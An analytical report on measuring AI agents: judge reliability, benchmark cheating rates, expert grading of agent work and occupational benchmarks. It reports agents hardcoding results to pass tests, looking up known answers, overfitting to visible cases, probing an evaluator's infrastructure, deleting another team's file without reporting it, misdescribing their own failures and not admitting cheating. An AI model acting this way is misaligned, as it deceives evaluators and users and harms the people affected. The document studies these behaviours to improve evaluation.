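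Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, then reading examples and adding conditions until the definition excludes false positives. They used such a definition to find faulty τ-bench tasks. The judge model gets the airline's policy, the transcript and the answer key. It flags a run only if the run failed, the agent followed the policy and reasonably did what the customer asked, and a fault in the benchmark best explains the failure. The judge must also cite evidence from the transcript, so a person can check its decision quickly.

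People then check a sample of the judge's decisions, preferably on transcripts that nobody used while writing the definition. Finally, the evaluators compare the findings with the results of the runs. If almost all attempts to cheat occurred in failed runs, for example, cheating can't have raised the score by much.

How much checking is needed depends on the claim. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent can delete a customer's database, so the search should miss as little as possible, even if people must discard many false alarms. Claiming that 5% of runs contain cheating requires estimates of both false alarms and missed cases. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, built a tool to search its past evaluations for cheating.

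### How far to trust the flags

A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 2,000 runs, and the judge flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cheated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent did not cheat | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

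Only 49% of the flags are right, and the flagged share of 9.25% is almost twice the true rate. If $q$ is the flagged share, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of honest runs that the judge flags, the true rate is

$$\frac{q-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.0925-0.05}{0.9-0.05} = 0.05$$

This correction requires both error rates, so people have to read some unflagged runs too. If they read 200 of the 1,815 and find one missed case, the estimate would be about nine in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50.

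Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. In a test set with 100 cheating runs and 100 honest ones, about 95% of the same judge's flags would be correct. That figure would be badly wrong for the full 2,000 runs.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. If they give the same label in a share $p_o$ of cases and would do so by chance in a share $p_e$, then

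$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The audits of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks include enough data to calculate kappa. The table compares the labels from Kirgis and colleagues with those from Amazon's researchers and two models.

| Other reviewer | Same label, out of 50 tasks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | 41 | 0.64 |
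| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0.44 |

Claude agreed with Kirgis and colleagues almost as closely as a second team of people did. This comparison may make both models look better than they are, though, because Kirgis and colleagues did their final manual check after seeing the models' flags.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

The leaderboard's researchers tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

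The researchers then searched 1,634 transcripts with Docent, a tool that runs on language models. The transcripts came from the benchmarks AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research). The researchers sorted what they found into six categories and had people check a sample of the flags to see how many were correct.

| Category | Main finding |
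|---|---|
| Broken instructions | The final answer broke an instruction in over 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench |
| Failed tool calls | Almost every run on SciCode and CORE-Bench had at least one |
| Obstacles in the environment | About 40% of failed tasks had one, such as a crashing browser or a missing file |
| Self-correction | Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed |
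| Checking the work | Agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed |
| Shortcuts | In eight AssistantBench cases, agents found the published answers online |

The figures for self-correction and checking don't show that these habits cause success, since agents may check their work more often on easy tasks. Suppose checking has no effect, and an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If it checks its work on 75% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each, it will succeed in 65% of the runs where it checked and 35% of the others. Checking would then appear to raise the success rate by 86%, close to the top of the range in the table. To measure the real effect, an experimenter would have to tell the agent to check its work in some runs and not in others.

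The eight AssistantBench cases are too few to have changed the scores much. On the other two benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The search also revealed that one harness for τ-bench gave the agent worked examples that included real tasks from the benchmark, so the researchers discarded that harness's results.

Transcripts also show differences between failures that get the same score. An agent scores 0 whether it books a flight with the wrong credit card or declines to answer. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

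The leaderboard's best-known result is that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy over a lower one in 21 of 36 comparisons across four models. The paper's abstract describes this as more reasoning "reducing accuracy" in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. The result therefore shows that extra reasoning didn't reliably help these models, but not that it hurt them.

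It also doesn't carry over to the newest models. The higher setting for the three Claude models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens. On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra did far better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

### Failures that persist in 2026

Several of the leaderboard's categories still apply to much stronger models. Examples include the broken instructions in ShellBench, the unrecovered tool errors in ThinkingBox and the setup problems in Terminal-Bench.

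*AgentSWE* gives a more detailed classification for models from 2026. In this benchmark, a coding agent (the builder) has to create or improve another agent. In ten of the 25 tasks, the builder creates the agent from scratch, given a written request, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two example cases. It can submit up to ten drafts and receives a score and comments on each draft's results on the examples. The finished agent then runs on six hidden cases, which also cover parts of the request that the examples leave out.

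Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each attempted the ten tasks once. Eleven of these 50 attempts ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. On the hidden cases, the same eleven averaged 9.9.

One program, built by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was supposed to answer business questions about any database. Instead, its 2,073 lines of code looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for those requests. Its final average on the examples was 96. On five of the six hidden cases, it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise the request. On the sixth, it failed because the database lacked a table it required.

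The drop to 9.9 probably exaggerates the usual gap, because picking the attempts that scored highest on two examples favors lucky ones, and the hidden cases cover more of the request. But the gap was still large without that selection when the researchers repeated all ten tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and more running time. The agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

In another part of AgentSWE, which has five tasks, the builder improves a working agent. The visible and hidden cases come from the same pool, so they don't differ in coverage. Builders raised the average score by 13.1 points on the visible cases but by only 1.8 points on the hidden ones. Some of that gap comes from choosing the draft with the best visible score. The transcripts and code also showed that builders had tailored the agent to the visible cases in 14 of 25 attempts.

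Reading the code alone would not have shown which agents worked. A model judge scored the source code of the agents that builders had created from scratch. Excluding agents built by Qwen3.6, those that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and the others averaged 45.8.

The most detailed counts come from tasks in which the builder adds features to an existing agent. In 33 attempts, the builder delivered something the researchers could run.

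| Failure | Attempts, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| A requested feature was missing, incomplete or never used | 28 |
| The finished agent failed a basic check or rejected valid input | 14 |
| The finished agent made a change that it should have refused | 14 |
| The builder tailored the agent to the example cases | 13 |
| The finished agent reported a result that its own records contradicted | 13 |
| The work used up its budget without reaching a stable result | 13 |

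Some of these failures are easy to miss. In one case, the user cancelled a job, and the agent built by GPT-5.6 Sol correctly marked it as cancelled but then accepted 80 late updates it should have ignored. A grader that looked only at the job's final status would have passed the agent.

AI tools proposed the labels in this classification and the researchers reviewed them, but the paper doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed. The broad pattern is convincing because 28 of 33 is a large share, but the order of the other categories could easily change with different reviewers. The study predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

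### How often agents cheat

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a shortcut may stop working if conditions change slightly, even though some people would count its success as a sign of skill. An agent that finds a published answer has shown that it can search, but it will need another method for a problem nobody has solved.

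The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where agents search simulated computer systems for a hidden string of text. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A language model checked each transcript for attempts to cheat. The rates below are from 475 runs per model, as reported in Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

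| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each rate has a standard error of at least 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and suggests that training methods matter more.

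AISI calls these rates lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. They are lower bounds only if false alarms are rarer than missed cases. If the monitor wrongly flagged 3% of honest runs, these false alarms would add almost three points to a true rate of 10%. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating.

The rates count attempts to cheat, most of which may not have affected a score. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing results, and they know of no successful cheating in the results they report. One attempt still set off a security alert. The agent's task was impossible because of a setup error, and the agent tried to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure but did no damage.

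AISI also asked the models about their behaviour afterwards. It reports that they did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Constantin's article puts this more strongly, saying that most would not admit to doing anything wrong. Some models described what they had done but said the rules allowed it, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Either way, an evaluator can't rely on an agent to report its own cheating.

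Newer models vary much more on a different test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores each of 20 models by the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

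| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts tampering with the grader, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

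With only 25 scenarios, the results depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A few different scenarios could therefore change the order at the top but could hardly close the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also did well on *CRM-Agent-Bench* and DeepSWE, so a high benchmark score doesn't mean that an agent rarely cheats.

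AISI's tasks require hacking within limits, while Gray Swan's are ordinary jobs, so the difference between about 12% and 1% for OpenAI's models doesn't show that they improved. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used a third set of tasks, with opportunities to take shortcuts such as skipping a required check. Its rates for 13 older models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

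Cheating rates can be far higher on some tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one benchmark. It also describes an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8. The model used to judge the transcripts classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

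Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their submissions. In one condition, the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. There, 33% of agents cheated when the record was empty, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

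Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection, as 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Agents might reasonably have read the instruction about visible tests as permission, so the 33% figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. The effect of seeing a cheat is better established because Vaid compared agents that differed only in what they had seen. This effect is a good reason for anyone who runs a team of agents to remove a rejected cheat from the shared record as well as marking it.

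### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript contains only the reasoning that the model wrote down. AISI found that models often took a prohibited action without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the flagged action, and AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Written reasoning can therefore confirm that a model recognised a rule, but missing reasoning doesn't show that a breach was an accident.

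Transcripts that show little misbehaviour are also hard to interpret. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so visible, since worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Transcripts also can't show how an agent would have done without cheating. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and reviewers find cheating in 20 of those passes. Counting the 20 as failures gives a score of 60%, and accepting them gives 80%. The agent could probably have solved some of the 20 honestly, so its real ability is somewhere in between. Likewise, in Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 may have been able to solve many of the problems whose solutions it looked up.

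For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating changed METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon enormously:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. To narrow it, METR would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again, since reading the same transcripts more carefully wouldn't help.

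## Having experts grade the finished work

An agent can fix a bug without cheating, pass every test and still write code that the project's maintainers don't want to keep. Tests check what the code does, but maintainers also care whether it follows the project's conventions and whether the next programmer will understand it. Other kinds of work, such as floor plans and research reports, may have no automatic test. Several groups have therefore asked experts to judge agents' finished work as they would judge a person's.

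### What software maintainers accept

In March 2026, METR published a study of patches (sets of changes to a project's code) that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which patches a project accepts. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Those three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

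The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest), and 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave a main reason for any refusal. They couldn't run the project's tests, but METR told them the patches had passed an automatic grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

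The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or 32 of 47, although all 47 had once been good enough for the projects. Maintainers disagree about style, and a project's standards can change, so a refusal may say little about the patch. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate}}{0.68}$$

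A model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as refused. METR had maintainers check 31 of these failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch for only one task. However, OpenAI found many more overly strict tests among the tasks that its o3 model struggled with.

After the adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the share of tasks on which the patch passed the tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

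METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. That would make 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large, but neither problem comes close to eliminating the gap.

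The maintainers refused patches mainly because they didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written. Only the first two reasons point to errors in the benchmark's grading. SWE-bench was not designed to measure style, so a patch that works but ignores the project's conventions should pass the benchmark.

The mix of reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

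METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more. Under this lower bar, the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so the maintainers weren't mainly rejecting good patches over minor flaws.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

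METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. But the study shows that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues without help, at least for models up to late 2025. It has no results for the models that now score above 90%.

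### Epoch AI tests agents on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested the best agents of the time on parts of Ho's job, and they failed every task. A larger test in October had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

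Epoch graded the work against a rubric, a list of requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they were graded on.

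A score of 65% can be much further from usable work than it sounds. If an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 82% per requirement, it does so in about 14% of attempts, and at 95%, in about 60%. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that agents were scoring points on the easier ones. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

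In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Every number in such a report could be correct, so a program that checks the arithmetic would pass it. A reader needs some research experience to see that the low token budget caused the failures.

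The agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it crammed so much information into a chart that the chart communicated little. Epoch's designer made a simple chart from the same request. But Epoch had already dropped a more basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates basic charting in its daily work.

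The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

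These results come from a handful of tasks at one small research organisation, whose staff also set the standard for their own jobs. They are good evidence that leading agents can't yet replace those employees, but much weaker evidence about workers in other fields, such as accountants.

### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and JobBench

Three larger benchmarks cover many occupations. They give very different impressions of how close agents are to professional standards.

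OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a task takes such a person about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compare and rank unlabelled work from an AI model and a professional. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work is judged at least as good.

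The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already completed. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, with a median working time of 11.5 hours. The projects cover architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

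*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on duties that workers want to hand over, based on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take on each of their duties. The researchers and paid experts built 130 tasks in 35 occupations, with half of the tasks in an easier set. A language model grades the work against an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. The criteria form chains, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so an agent that reaches the right number through a wrong step gets no credit for that chain.

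| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | JobBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work | Completed freelance projects | Duties that workers want to delegate |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | Human evaluators | A language model |
| Success | At least as good as a professional's work | Work that a client would accept | Weighted share of chains completed |
| Score in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | None |
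| Latest score here | Above 70% (leading models, May 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |

The GDPval figure for 2026 comes from Li and colleagues, and the JobBench figure is for the harder set. The results from all three benchmarks exclude GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what agents can do in December.

In 2025, the best model on GDPval matched or beat a professional in almost half of comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of its projects. Scores can also differ widely for a single model, as with GPT-5.5, which scored 42.7% on JobBench and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

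Much of the difference comes from the type of work. GDPval includes some design files and video, but many of its tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or slides, which language models can produce by writing text and code. Freelance projects often require an agent to operate professional design software and notice what looks or sounds wrong. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Claude Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' versions, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and no client would have accepted it as finished work.

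According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents' success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects take people longer, whereas it does on METR's mostly technical tasks. In July, agents still couldn't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will do on a random freelance project.

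GDPval and JobBench also differ in how much of the work someone has done before the agent starts. GDPval's requests contain the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse when given less. In a GDPval task for reporters, the agent edits a story from a packet of sources. The corresponding JobBench task provides water-quality data, government guidance and surveillance data from different years. The agent has to find where pollution exceeded the limits and which communities are at risk before it can write.

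The scores also measure different things. JobBench gives credit for each chain separately, so an agent that scores 45.9% may not have produced one complete piece of work. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit, so a good animation can fail because of a missing source file. When Scale AI reviewed the failures at the benchmark's launch, 45.6% were below a professional standard, and 35.7% had incomplete or unusable files, such as videos that stopped early.

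The choice of tasks can raise or lower a score. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing occupations by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few fields. Their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and the best model scored 12% on it in November 2026. Neither that score nor a GDPval score above 70% estimates the share of all work that agents can do.

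Progress on the Remote Labor Index has been fast, but better models account for only part of it. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents stronger harnesses, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The budget was $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's higher prices would otherwise have caused the limit to cut off more of its projects. Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, is too large to attribute to chance, but the two-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

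### How much experts disagree

When two experts compared the same pair of GDPval submissions, they agreed only 71% of the time. If they had a 50% chance of agreeing by luck, their Cohen's kappa was 0.42, lower than the agreement between the two teams that audited τ-bench. Good professional work can take many forms, and the graders also considered style and layout, so some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste.

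Disagreement can make very weak and very strong agents look more alike. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each expert independently gets it wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2=0.71$$

This gives an error rate of about 18%. At that rate, an agent whose work really matches the professional's on 5% of tasks would appear to match or beat the professional's on 21%, because experts would wrongly prefer some of its failures. An agent that really succeeds on 90% would score only 76%.

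This exaggerates the effect for very bad work, since few experts would disagree about an empty folder. But the effect may be another reason why GDPval scores were closer to 50% than scores on the Remote Labor Index, where failures were often obvious. Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts grade each of three attempts per task, which makes an average more precise but doesn't remove the bias towards 50%, because the same kind of error recurs in every comparison.

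Even when experts agree on how good a piece of work is, the success rate depends on the rating they require. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that rated AI's work from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that someone could use the work without edits, and a 9 meant that it was superior. In late 2025, models reached a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of a 9 never exceeded 50%, regardless of how long they had. These results don't establish Fortune's conclusion that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that require several steps, creativity or precision, because many such jobs don't require superior work. The article also gives no figure for how often people achieve a 9.

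METR's 68% is useful because it shows how harshly the graders judge work that is known to be acceptable. Epoch defined acceptable work as 100% without measuring what its employees achieve, so a few points of the shortfall might disappear if Epoch graded its own employees' work blind.

### Language models as judges

Expert grading is slow. GDPval needs nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. Grading a full run of JobBench with a cheap language model costs less than $2, but its grades may not mean the same thing as an expert's.

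For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to grade like the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, only five points less than they agreed with each other. But an automatic grader can repeat the same mistaken preference on every task, whereas different experts' mistakes partly cancel out. OpenAI doesn't consider the model a full substitute for experts.

The Center for AI Safety found a much bigger problem when it built a judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an agent that opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human graders' rate. They then applied it to two newer models.

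| Models | Success according to people | Success according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge must have accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failed projects and 11% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Failures outnumbered successes by more than ten to one, so these false passes more than doubled both models' scores.

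For example, GPT-5.5 failed a task that required turning a scanned plan and photos of a bathroom into a 3D model and realistic pictures of the new design. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was a crude shape without textures. A judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software. The newer agents had become better at making work look finished, but the judge was no better at checking it.

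The Center for AI Safety says agents are weakest at operating such software, though they have improved at it since July. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge built on a newer model might catch the fake picture, but the agents it would judge have improved too. The old judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for spotting progress.

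Features of a text unrelated to its quality can also sway a model's grade. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) gave model judges altered versions of work whose correct grade was already known. Some changes, such as extra spaces or blank lines, should not have affected the grade, while others made good work break the rules. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks, and on two of them, layout changes made judges least reliable on average.

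Dev and colleagues also edited agent transcripts, some to meet the requirements and others to break them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of the 16 that met the requirements, but only 11 of the 16 that broke them. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 12 that met them and 14 that broke them, so it was more likely to reject good work. With 16 transcripts of each kind, these differences could be due to chance. The study also used only ten examples from each of the other benchmarks, and all of its judges date from 2025 or earlier. Its method is a good model for testing judges, but its results are not a sound basis for choosing one in late 2026.

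JobBench reduces the room for such mistakes by asking about specific facts. Its judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave scores within 0.7% of those from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. This shows that a cheaper judge can replace an expensive one, but both could accept the same wrong answer. Comparing the judge's scores with those of experts who grade the same work would be more informative.

Asking a model to choose between its own work and a person's may be especially risky. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output even when the human work was better. The agents also tended to settle for their first attempt, perhaps because they found few faults in it.

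### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do.

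The evidence that a gap exists is much better than the evidence that it is growing. In Epoch's October test, the same models did better on coding and data analysis than on designing experiments and interpreting them. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests. Each comparison uses the same agents throughout, and METR's also uses the same tasks, so the gap isn't just a result of comparing easy benchmarks with hard ones.

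*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the same unevenness in Claude Fable 5.2, which Mollick used before its release. Mollick considers the model as good as a human expert at many tasks but well behind in parts of other tasks, and finds the gaps harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. This is one person's impression, though it fits GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget.

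Whether the gap is growing depends partly on how one measures it, and METR's trend is too uncertain to show whether it is. The table compares the best scores over about eight months each on SWE-bench Pro, which has automatic tests, and the Remote Labor Index. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| | First score | Last score | Gain in points | Score multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
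|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 57.0 | 3.4 | 13 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% | 13.3 | 6.3 | 7 |

Agents' scores rose by far more percentage points on the checkable tasks, but by a larger ratio on the freelance projects. Odds are probably the fairest scale, since a ten-point gain means something different at 5% than at 50%, and they favour the checkable tasks by a smaller margin than points do. But SWE-bench Pro contained many broken tasks, and the agents on the Remote Labor Index got better harnesses over time, so the comparison can't establish which kind of task agents improved on more. The gap in points will also eventually shrink anyway, because programming scores can barely rise once they reach 99%.

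Epoch's results offer another test, because Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The October index scores come from Mantell and Stewart, and the November score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
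| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model improved on benchmarks but not on Epoch's tasks, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would predict. Anthropic's newer model improved on both. The chasm between benchmarks and real work may therefore depend on how a developer trains its models, rather than being a general feature of AI progress. This is only a possibility, because the comparison covers about a dozen tasks and two pairs of models.

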